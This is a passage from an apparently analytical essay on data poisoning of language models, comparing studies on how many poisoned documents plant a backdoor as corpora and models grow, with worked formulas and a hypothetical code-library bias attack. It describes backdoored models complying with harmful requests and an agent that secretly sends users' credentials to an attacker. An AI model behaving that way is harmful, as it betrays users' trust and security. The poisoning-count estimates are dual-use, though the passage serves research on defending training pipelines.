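
The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for all the models overlapped throughout training. If clean text diluted the poison, the larger models should have lagged behind. Halfway through training, a 13-billion-parameter model and a 600-million-parameter model have each seen about half of their poisoned documents, but the larger one has read over 20 times as much clean text.

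### How much growth these results allow

The team tried three counts, so we know only that the minimum lay between 100 and 250 for each of the eight combinations. It could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the corpus grew 43-fold. For models that grow along with their data, this limits the growth exponent *α* to about 0.24, which rules out square-root growth but not very slow growth. The similar perplexity curves suggest that the exponent is below this limit, but they don't determine its value.

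Even an *α* of 0.24 wouldn't help a defender much, because the number of poisoned files needed would only double from the largest corpus in these experiments to the Stack v3 training subset.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might have offset some of the dilution in the larger corpora. The half-corpus and double-corpus runs control for this by keeping the model the same while the data grows fourfold. If 100 documents were too few for the half corpus, a fixed share would have required at least 400 for the double corpus. Since 250 were enough, the required number didn't grow in proportion to the corpus in these runs either.

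Square-root growth is harder to rule out from these runs. The required count would only double over a fourfold range of corpus sizes, and a rise from 110 to 220 documents would fit between the tested values of 100 and 250. Such a rise is unlikely because the attack was about equally strong at all the corpus sizes, but a few runs with 150 or 200 documents would have been more convincing.

These runs also stop at 40 tokens per parameter. The largest StarCoder2 model had about 61 tokens of distinct training data per parameter, not counting repeats. It is therefore still somewhat unclear whether the count stays flat when a modestly sized model trains on a very large corpus.

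### Denser batches needed more poison

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied how the arrangement of the poison matters by continuing the pretraining of a partly trained model with poison mixed in. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, EleutherAI's open family of language models. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which is harder than producing gibberish because the model still has to write sensible text.

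In one set of runs, the team trained for 300 steps and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the samples, or roughly 300 to 15,000 samples. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far. At a lower poisoning rate, the model took longer to see the same number and trained on more clean text, but this made little difference to the success rate.

The number of poisoned samples in each batch did matter. Each training step processes one batch, here of 1,024 samples, and then adjusts the model's parameters. The team poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each affected batch, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when the percentage was higher. At a given percentage, the spacing of the poisoned batches hardly affected that total.

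The team hypothesizes that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments, or "sequential gradient steps", on poisoned data. The model makes one adjustment per batch, so a thousand poisoned samples produce about ten adjustments at a density of 10%, four at 25% and two at 50%. The team didn't test this explanation separately, and they expect density not to matter in realistic attacks, where a batch rarely contains many poisoned samples.

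If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why clean data hinders the attacker so little. A few hundred files scattered over a large corpus nearly always land in different batches, so each one contributes to a separate adjustment. Adding clean files lengthens the gaps between these adjustments but doesn't reduce their number.

Density might matter more for code than for ordinary text, though. If each repository is a single training example, as in StarCoder2's data, an attacker who puts 250 files into 25 repositories would supply about 25 poisoned examples, or perhaps a few more if the developer splits long ones. Under the sequential-steps hypothesis, these should be less effective than 250 separate examples.

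A further Pythia experiment kept the poison the same and varied the amount of clean training before it. The team took the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, or about 73 billion to 298 billion tokens, and trained each version on ten batches made up entirely of poison. The attack reached a high success rate on all three versions after four batches, which shows that a model late in pretraining is no harder to poison than one a quarter of the way through. Because no clean text was mixed with the poison, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dilution.

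Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples. Concentrating the samples this way is very inefficient, so an attacker who scattered them across batches would need far fewer.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 samples

For fine-tuning, the team used Meta's open assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They shuffled the poisoned samples into clean datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The backdoor's success rate again depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

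The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. For every poisoned sample, the team also added one harmful request with a refusal, to teach the model to refuse such requests when the trigger was absent. The clean examples closest to the planted behaviour therefore stayed in proportion to the poison. As a result, the experiment mostly measured the effect of unrelated data, as the code experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues did.

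The team repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The harmful-request backdoor needed more samples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama. The team couldn't determine why, since OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

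The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 samples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned ones to exceed 80% at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. Llama showed the same pattern. The developer chooses the learning rate and the attacker usually won't know it, so it is hard to give a single number of poisoned samples that an attack needs.

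The count was flat except when all the poison came at the end of fine-tuning. Llama then needed fewer poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 than in a set of 10,000. The earlier clean training seems to have made the backdoor harder to plant, which had not happened in the Pythia experiment. The team have no good explanation. Files from public repositories would normally be shuffled into a corpus, so the results with random order are more relevant here.

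### What log log growth means in numbers

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues look for formulas that predict the attack success rate from the number of poisoned samples, *β*, and the size of the dataset, *n*. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of simple operations and keeps the short formulas that fit the data well. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*).

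Each additional poisoned sample multiplies the term 0.86^*β* by 0.86, so the exponent shrinks towards zero. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so the success rate climbs towards a ceiling of 86%. A larger *n* slows the climb. To find how many poisoned samples a given success rate takes, one can divide by 0.86, take logarithms twice and solve for *β*:

*β* = ln(ln *n* / ln(0.86 / ASR)) / ln(1 / 0.86).

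The dataset size *n* appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm, hence "log log". Squaring *n* doubles ln *n*, which adds ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.86), or about 4.6, to the count. The attacker therefore needs about five more poisoned samples when the dataset grows from a thousand samples to a million, and another five when it grows from a million to a trillion.

The next table shows this calculation for a success rate of 80% and compares it with the other two kinds of growth, starting from the same 30 poisoned samples.

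| Samples in the dataset | Log log growth | Square-root growth | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 95 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 35 | 950 | 30,000 |
| 528 million | 37 | about 22,000 | about 16 million |

The experiments covered only the first three rows. The last two show the shape of the curve and are not predictions for a corpus the size of StarCoder2's, because the formula describes fine-tuning one model with one backdoor. Over the tested range, the rise from 30 to 34 corresponds to an *α* of roughly 0.02.

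The formula for the switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo is (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*β*). It gives 32 to 37 poisoned samples for a success rate of 80%, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, probably because the published 0.9 is rounded to one decimal place. A value of 0.94 or 0.95 would fit much better. The exact value doesn't affect the relative growth. When the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the count rises by about 17%, for example from 60 to 70.

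The best formula for pretraining doesn't contain *n*. This finding comes from the Pythia experiments, not the 72 models, although the results from the 72 models agree with it. The formula gives a 90% success rate at *β* = 4, so *β* apparently counts batches made up entirely of poison. If so, the finding rests on one model and a fourfold range of earlier clean training.

The team warn that many formulas would fit about as well, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different one. They also deliberately chose formulas that included dataset size, so the slight growth in fine-tuning may partly reflect that choice. The "log log" form shouldn't be treated as a law. A constant count, log log growth and a power of 0.03 are practically indistinguishable over a hundredfold range, with no difference that would matter to an attacker.

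### Later tests with other behaviours

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a very simple behaviour. They fine-tuned versions of Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In 5 to 250 of those examples, a harmful request ended with a trigger word and the reply was just "Sure".

The share of triggered requests that the models answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The models often went on to give a harmful answer, although the training data contained none. For the smaller model, the rate of harmful answers levelled off at around 80% above about 50 poisoned examples. Neither threshold moved noticeably with dataset size, although 50 examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest. If the thresholds grew with the square root of dataset size, a threshold of 50 in the smallest set would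 have risen to about 160 in the largest, and the tests would probably have shown that.

GPT-3.5-turbo had the same threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 and 2,500, but it stopped after "Sure" without giving a harmful answer, and adding more poisoned examples didn't change this. The attack therefore succeeded completely when measured by the rate of "Sure" replies but failed when measured by the rate of harmful answers.

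Tan and colleagues then removed every harmful request from the fine-tuning data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. It took about 150 poisoned examples for the "Sure" rate to reach 100%. Changing what the examples contained therefore tripled the number needed, while making the dataset ten times larger had no clear effect.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a much more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, as an agent that performs software tasks by issuing commands. The agent behaved normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, it also issued a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its replies. The attacker trains and publishes the model, as in the study by Tran and colleagues. But the experiment varied the numbers of poisoned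 and benign examples separately, which few studies do.

The 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. The team counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the extra command on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this level, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The backdoor was commonly installed in runs with about 1,000 or more.

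They conclude that the number of poisoned files matters, not their share of the corpus. They report "no steady trend at all" when the runs are grouped by share, but their figures look less clear-cut than that.

| Poisoned share of examples | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| up to 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15% to 25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25% to 35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35% to 45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45% to 55% | 12 of 25 |
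| 55% to 65% | 17 of 20 |
| above 65% | 4 of 4 |

Installation becomes more common as the share of poisoned examples rises, apart from a dip in the middle that could easily be chance. This is expected, because the benign data varied only fourfold, so runs with more poisoned examples usually also had a higher share.

The failures at high shares are better evidence that the count matters. A few hundred poisoned examples making up nearly half of a small dataset worked less well than a larger number making up a third of a bigger one, which shouldn't happen if only the share mattered. Training was also shorter on the small datasets, because every run made two passes over its data. But fewer than 750 poisoned examples also failed when mixed with all 3,181 benign ones, where training was longer, so short training can't be the whole explanation.

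The count could still grow moderately with the corpus, because results near the threshold were too erratic to rule it out. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Square-root growth would have doubled the threshold between the smallest and largest amounts of benign data, and noise this large could hide that. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to estimate the chance of installation for any particular combination.

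The benign examples clearly affected how well the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than benign examples did the same. An attacker who wants to steal credentials unnoticed needs the behaviour to be rare on ordinary requests, but the makers of PlotFern would be happy for the model to recommend their library to everyone.

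### A flat count and the number 250

In a public summary, Souly and colleagues write that as few as 250 malicious documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". This combines two claims. Every experiment described above supports the first, that the count barely depends on the size of the corpus, within the range it tested. The second, that the count is 250, applies to backdoors that produce gibberish in one pretraining setup, where the experiment tested three counts and 250 was the smallest that worked.

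Other behaviours and setups gave quite different counts:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Training | Clean data or corpus | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | gibberish | pretraining, 600M to 13B | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | switch to German | continued pretraining, Pythia 6.9B | 73 to 298 billion tokens beforehand | about 4,100, in full batches |
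| Souly and colleagues | switch to German | fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | compliance with harmful requests | fine-tuning, Llama 8B | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 30 to 34 for 80%, by the fitted formula |
| Tan and colleagues | replying "Sure" | fine-tuning, Llama 1B and 8B | 1,000 to 10,000 samples | about 50, or 150 without harmful requests |
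| Pallakonda and colleagues | hidden command | fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | 795 to 3,181 benign samples | none below 750, common from 1,000 |

In the two rows for the switch to German, neither the number of poisoned samples nor the number of adjustments carried over from one setup to the other. The same team planted much the same behaviour in both models, but needed about 50 times as many samples for Pythia as for GPT-3.5-turbo. The number of adjustments doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-3.5-turbo trained on one sample at a time, so it made 50 to 90 adjustments on poisoned data, while Pythia made only four, each on a full batch.

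*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar result, in which 90 poisoned samples gave a backdoor triggered by input length an average success rate of about 91%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, reports that after post-training, 250 poisoned documents produced a success rate of 0% in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, while 50,000 produced 20.8% in the larger model. Post-training may have removed an effect that the 250 documents originally had.

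A flat count doesn't apply to every kind of damage, either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, *ε* is the poisoning rate by tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and stage of training. In this formula the share is what counts, so adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison reduces the damage. Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies and didn't measure attack success, so their result doesn't contradict the flat count.

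Training reduces a model's average error over the whole corpus, and poisoned files that make up a fraction *ε* of the corpus get weight *ε* in that average. This may be why the fraction affects the model's behaviour on ordinary text, where clean data trains the model towards normal behaviour, but hardly affects its behaviour after a rare trigger.

An untriggered bias, such as a general preference for PlotFern, falls somewhere in between. All the backdoor experiments in this section used triggers, and nearly all the clean data they added was irrelevant to the planted behaviour, so they don't show that the count would stay constant if clean code for the same task grew with the corpus.

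### Pretraining on code

None of these experiments pretrained a model on code, and none tried to make a model suggest an insecure method or a particular library, so they may be weak evidence about the attack that matters for a large code model. Souly and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing their backdoors as a narrow selection and leaving open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

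Another of their appendices strengthens the objection somewhat. It sorts known backdoors by how complicated a change they make to the model's output. In most of them, including gibberish, the output collapses after the trigger. The team name two exceptions, one of which is inserting vulnerabilities into code. A model with that backdoor must still write a sensible program and fit the insecure part into it. So by the team's classification, insecure suggestions belong to a harder group than gibberish, which took 250 documents. This is a guess, but a preference for a library might be easier to plant than a vulnerability, since it can come down to a few tokens in an import statement.

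The objection casts much more doubt on the specific number of poisoned files than on the finding that this number does not grow with the corpus. The amount of unrelated clean data had little effect on an attack's success when the target behavior was gibberish, a change of language, compliance with harmful requests or a one-word reply. Results for a hidden command were similar but noisier. This pattern held in pretraining and fine-tuning, and in models from several developers. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled and tripled their clean code, the success rate of their 160 poisoned files changed only slightly. Code is unlikely to behave very differently in this respect, at least when the trigger is rare. But the number of files needed differed more than a hundredfold between setups, so getting a figure for code models would require pretraining them on corpora of several sizes and finding the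 smallest number of poisoned files that works at each size.

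## When clean code competes with the poison

A general preference for PlotFern competes with every clean chart program that uses another library, and a larger corpus contains more of those programs. The flat count found for backdoors with a rare trigger may therefore not hold for an untriggered bias, or for the biases that Schuster and colleagues planted in their untargeted attacks, where the insecure option competed with ordinary uses of the same modules.

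### A learner that copies frequencies

A simple model shows how much the competition could matter. It is an illustration and doesn't describe how language models really learn. Suppose a learner chooses between a secure and an insecure option in proportion to how often it saw each one in the same context. With *p* poisoned and *c* clean examples of that context, it picks the insecure option with probability

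*s* = *p* / (*p* + *c*).

To reach a given *s*, the attacker needs

*p* = *c* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

poisoned examples. That is as many as there are clean ones for a probability of 50%, and a ninth as many for 10%.

If one ordinary file in 10,000 contains the context, a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files holds 8 clean examples and a corpus of 100 million files holds 10,000. With 160 poisoned files added to each, the learner picks the insecure option 95% of the time after training on the small set and less than 2% of the time after training on the large one.

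The next table gives the number of poisoned files that the model requires for a probability of 10%.

| Context | 80,000 files | 100 million files | 528 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, in 1 file of 100 | 89 | about 111,000 | about 587,000 |
| Uncommon task, in 1 file of 10,000 | 1 | about 1,100 | about 5,900 |
| Rare task, in 1 file of a million | 1 | about 11 | about 59 |
| Feature of one project with 40 clean files | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |
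| String that only poisoned files contain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the three tasks, the number of poisoned files needed grows in proportion to the corpus (*α* = 1), however rare the task is. A rarely used programming interface takes far fewer poisoned files, but it also gives the attacker fewer victims, since few programmers will ask for it.

In the row for a single project, the trigger is an ordinary feature of someone's code. Halloway Maps, for example, might have published 40 chart programs that have the firm's name at the top and use an established library. Those programs compete with the poison, but their number doesn't rise when everyone else publishes more code, so the number of poisoned files needed stays flat. If the trigger were a feature that thousands of projects share, such as a popular web framework, the number of clean examples would again grow with the corpus.

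The number of poisoned files needed depends heavily on how success is defined. An attacker satisfied with at least one hit in ten samples on half of the prompts needs a probability of only 6.7% per sample. Against 10,000 clean examples, that takes about 720 poisoned files, compared with 10,000 for a probability of 50%.

If a tool shows only the most likely suggestion, a minority of poisoned examples may be enough to determine it, because the clean examples may be divided among several options. If five established libraries have 2,000 chart programs each, 2,001 PlotFern programs would make PlotFern the most common choice with just 17% of the total.

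### What the code experiments say about this model

The path-traversal trial of Aghakhani and colleagues is consistent with frequency matching, even though the success rate hardly moved when they tripled the clean data. There were 160 poisoned files, against only about 30 clean files on the same task in the smallest set and about 90 in the largest. A model that copies frequencies would pick the insecure option 84% of the time in the smallest set and 64% in the largest. At either rate, ten samples would include at least one insecure result on practically every prompt, so the success rate would stay flat.

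The model overestimates how well the attack works. It predicts a success rate of nearly 100% for path traversal, but the measured rate was about 80%. For cross-site scripting, with roughly 450 competing clean files, it predicts that the attack succeeds on 95% of prompts. The actual rate must have been below 42%, the average over all four weaknesses, since this was the hardest one to plant. One likely reason is that CodeGen had already been trained on far more clean code during pretraining, and the model counts only fine-tuning files.

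Yan and colleagues' results help show which clean files to count. Their fine-tuning data contained 140 insecure files and about 120 secure ones, including the 20 unaltered originals that they added. If the trigger had no effect, the model would therefore write insecure code about half the time on every prompt. The fine-tuned model did so in 44.5% of samples with the comment trigger and almost never without it. The secure files mostly affected output on prompts that resembled them, and prompts with the trigger didn't resemble them enough. When the trigger was an import statement, the difference between output with and without it was much less clear.

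### Contradictory answers at known frequencies

Frequency matching has been tested directly only outside code. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that copies frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of exactly 50%.

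When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Much of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In a further set of models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was between 49.3% and 50.7%, so these models had no noticeable preference for the truth.

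Random errors had less influence than consistent ones. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the time when each wrong solution contained a different kind of mistake, although smaller models showed no such preference on the same corpus. Poisoned files are consistent by design, all recommending the same library or the same insecure option, so training can't be relied on to filter them out as noise. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception. The largest model in that test gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

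Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it ranked the false solution higher in 90%. So the model usually ranks the more frequent answer higher, but these figures don't confirm the formula *p* / (*p* + *c*), because they count every pair in which the false solution ranked higher, regardless of the margin. A model that reproduced the frequencies exactly would have ranked the false solution higher in every pair.

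Research on factual knowledge shows a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this correlation appears early in pretraining. But *LMEnt* (2025), which followed individual facts over intervals of 20,000 training steps, found many exceptions. Models newly learned about 8% of the facts that came up one to ten times in an interval, and forgot about 5% of those that came up more than a thousand times. These exceptions matter because an attacker usually cares about a single preference, and frequency is a poor predictor for a single fact even though it works well on average.

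### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied an effect that needs no trigger, in a much larger corpus. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. Generating the 2,000 articles needed cost five dollars. For the same poisoning rate, the technology news site TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

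This attack is closer to the PlotFern case than any of the backdoors are, because the false articles had no special trigger and had to compete with accurate text about vaccines. TechSpot reports that poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover. A frequency model with a separate tally for each context can't explain this spread to other subjects.

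The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for a training corpus 20 times as large, at 2 trillion tokens, so they evidently assumed that the poisoned share had to stay at 0.001%. If the attack instead needed a fixed number of articles, 2,000 would still be enough.

The estimate is therefore projected from an assumption about scaling, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. TechSpot reports that the team gradually lowered the percentage of misinformation, but in a corpus of a given size this also lowers the number of misinformation articles. The frequency model would support the larger figure if accurate text about vaccines grows in proportion to the corpus, which seems likely for a web crawl.

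### Why average damage follows the share

Halder and colleagues fitted a power law, Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*, where Δ is the rise in perplexity on clean text and *ε* is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. If *C* and *a* stay the same as the corpus doubles in size, an attacker needs twice as many poisoned tokens to cause the same rise in perplexity, whatever the value of *a*.

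In their runs, *C* and *a* both drifted somewhat during the training of a 774-million-parameter model, and at a comparable stage of training both were somewhat higher in larger models. Applying a fitted curve to a much larger model is therefore risky.

The exponent wasn't a whole number, which Halder and colleagues found surprising. With a share *ε* of poison, the training loss is

(1 − *ε*) × *L*_clean + *ε* × *L*_poison.

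Poisoning a small share *ε* of the data moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*. If the clean model is at the lowest point of a smooth loss curve, where the curve is flat, this move raises the clean loss only in proportion to *ε*². Halving the poisoned share would then cut that increase to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth problems of this kind allow only whole-number exponents, normally 2, so a fractional exponent requires something beyond these conditions.

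They supply it in a simplified model that they can solve exactly. The learner has to estimate many separate quantities, and each training example provides information about one of them. Extreme values are fairly common in the data, and the learner clips them at a threshold. A high threshold preserves more of the clean signal but gives each poisoned example more influence. With the best threshold, the damage depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity:

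- **Scarce clean data:** Δ is proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)).
- **Ample clean data:** Δ is proportional to *ε*^(2−2/*q*).

Here *q* measures how quickly extreme values become rarer. For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so halving the share reduces the damage by 29% when clean data is scarce and by 50% when it is ample. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents.

The difference comes from how many clean examples each quantity has. When a quantity has only a handful, a single poisoned example can pull the estimate far off, and the poisoned share determines only how many quantities the poison reaches. When every quantity has many clean examples, they dilute the poison everywhere. Rare and common programming interfaces differ in much the same way.

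A backdoor with a unique trigger is probably best understood as the extreme case of scarce clean data, because no clean file shows the model what to do after the trigger. Adding clean files shrinks the planted behaviour's contribution to the average loss but doesn't contradict the behaviour, so it can be strong even when that contribution is tiny.

The step from the simplified model to real language models is much less secure. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that ending training after a finite time has the same effect as the clipping threshold, so the exponent would start near 1 early in training, then fall in smaller models and rise in larger ones. They also say that the law may not extend to very small poisoning rates, where an attack through public repositories would normally fall.

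### When clean data helps the backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data for the same task can make a triggered backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to name birds. The 600 poisoned requests began with the name Michael, and their answers were outdated American bird names. The clean requests began with other names, and their answers were current bird names.

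The team then asked the model general questions and counted the answers that sounded as if they came from the 19th century. With the poisoned examples alone, 8.1% of the answers to Michael sounded that way. With 20,000 clean examples added, the share rose to 71.9%, and such answers remained rare for other names.

The clean examples answered the same requests differently and outnumbered the poisoned ones 33 to 1. A model that ignored the name and matched the proportions in its training data would have given the old-fashioned answer about 3% of the time. The contrast between the two sets apparently taught the model that the name Michael determined which answer to give.

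Another experiment shows how much this depends on the trigger. The poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones answered Michael in German 72% of the time. When the team removed the names from both sets, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Replacing the ordinary lists with unrelated instruction data also reduced the rate to zero.

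Clarke and colleagues propose a small regression model to explain this. With *p* poisoned and *c* clean examples, the share of the planted trait that appears after the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*p* + *b*/(*a* + *qc*)).

The constants *a* and *b* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The variable *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and is unrelated to the *q* of Halder and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *b* = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

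Without a trigger, more clean data lowers the probability *p* / (*p* + *c*), because each clean example is a reason to choose the other option. When there is a trigger, clean examples are also evidence that the trigger explains the unusual behaviour, so more clean data raises *L*.

Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier result that fits this contrast. Schrodi and colleagues tried to pass a trait from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, and replacing a quarter of that data with data from an unbiased model almost eliminated the trait. Simple frequency matching would have left about three-quarters of the effect, so clean data can apparently weaken a bias even more than the formula suggests.

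Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that competing clean code doesn't necessarily hurt a triggered backdoor, even when there is a great deal of it, but they don't establish that a Halloway Maps backdoor gets easier with every clean chart program on GitHub. The researchers fine-tuned small models and didn't test pretraining. They also found that, at very low poisoning rates, more clean data weakened the effect again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A few hundred files in a pretraining corpus are usually sparser than that.

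### Repetition, order and a minimum number

The frequency model also leaves out when and how often a language model trains on each file. The formula implies that extra passes over the whole corpus make no difference, but they weakened the attack in the ten-pass run by Aghakhani and colleagues. Order matters too. Souly and colleagues mixed in the poison in different ways, all of which worked almost perfectly at first. Further clean training then slowly weakened the switch to German, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

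The model's least realistic feature is that a single poisoned file can be enough. In the experiment with lists of numbers, Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 poisoned examples before Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German, even with 100,000 clean ones. One can add a minimum *m* to the frequency model by taking whichever requirement is larger:

*N* = max(*m*, *c* × *s* / (1 − *s*)).

Suppose the minimum *m* is 250, a figure borrowed from the gibberish backdoor purely for illustration, and the target probability is 10%. The number of poisoned files needed then stays at 250 until the corpus contains 2,250 clean examples of the context. The corpus reaches that point at 225,000 files if the task appears in one file in 100, at 22.5 million if it appears in one in 10,000, and at 2.25 billion if it appears in one in a million. Beyond that size, the number needed grows in proportion to the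 corpus.

An experiment on a small corpus could therefore find that the number of poisoned files needed for an untriggered bias stays constant as the corpus grows, and this could be quite wrong for a large corpus. The fine-tuning sets in the code experiments had at most 240,000 files, which is small enough to cause this problem for all but the most common tasks.

Drawing charts is a fairly common task. If one file in a thousand draws charts, StarCoder2's 528 million training files include 528,000 chart programs, and the makers of PlotFern would need nearly 59,000 poisoned files to get a 10% share of the suggestions. Under the same assumptions, a backdoor tied to a string that appears nowhere else would still need 250 poisoned files.

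## How model size changes the count

The calculations so far leave out model size. It may take fewer poisoned files to bias a larger model trained on the same corpus, but developers usually train larger models on more data.

Some studies find that larger models are easier to poison, some find that they are harder, and others find no trend. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies compare different things.

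### Same corpus, larger corpus or same fine-tuning set

To isolate the effect of size, researchers can train a small and a large model on the same poisoned corpus, which keeps the number of poisoned files and the poisoning rate equal for both. The small model still gets more training data per parameter, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate size.

Researchers can also enlarge the corpus along with the model. Souly and colleagues did this and found that the number of poisoned files needed stayed nearly constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This is closer to what developers do, so the result is more useful for predicting how many files an attacker needs, but it mixes the effect of a larger model with that of more clean data. If researchers hold the poisoning rate constant instead of the number of poisoned files, the larger model is trained on more poisoned files, and the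 attack may be stronger for that reason alone.

Fine-tuning existing models of several sizes on the same small dataset takes the least compute, so researchers can test much larger models. However, those models may differ in their pretraining data and safety training as well as their size. The results show how easily a finished model picks up a new behaviour, which is weak evidence about poison scattered through pretraining.

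The growth formula can include model size. If *M* is the number of parameters and *D* the size of the corpus, suppose an attack needs

*N* = *K* × *D*^*α* / *M*^*γ*

poisoned files, where *K* is a constant and *γ* measures how much a larger model reduces the count. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, *N* is proportional to *M*^(*α* − *γ*). The count then stays flat whenever *α* and *γ* are equal, even if neither is zero.

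Suppose *α* and *γ* are both 0.25. An attacker would need 44% fewer poisoned files for a model ten times as large trained on the same corpus, and the same number if the corpus were also ten times as large. If only the corpus grew tenfold, the attacker would need 78% more. The flat count alone can't rule this out. Souly and colleagues also varied the corpus for a model of fixed size, and those runs suggest that *α* is small, at least for gibberish. If so, *γ* must be small too.

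Most studies report how often an attack succeeds with a given amount of poison, rather than measuring *N*. If an attack succeeds more often on a larger model, that model probably needs fewer poisoned files to reach the same success rate, but how many fewer depends on how steeply success rises with the number of files. To find out, researchers have to test several counts at each model size.

### A command-line agent at three sizes

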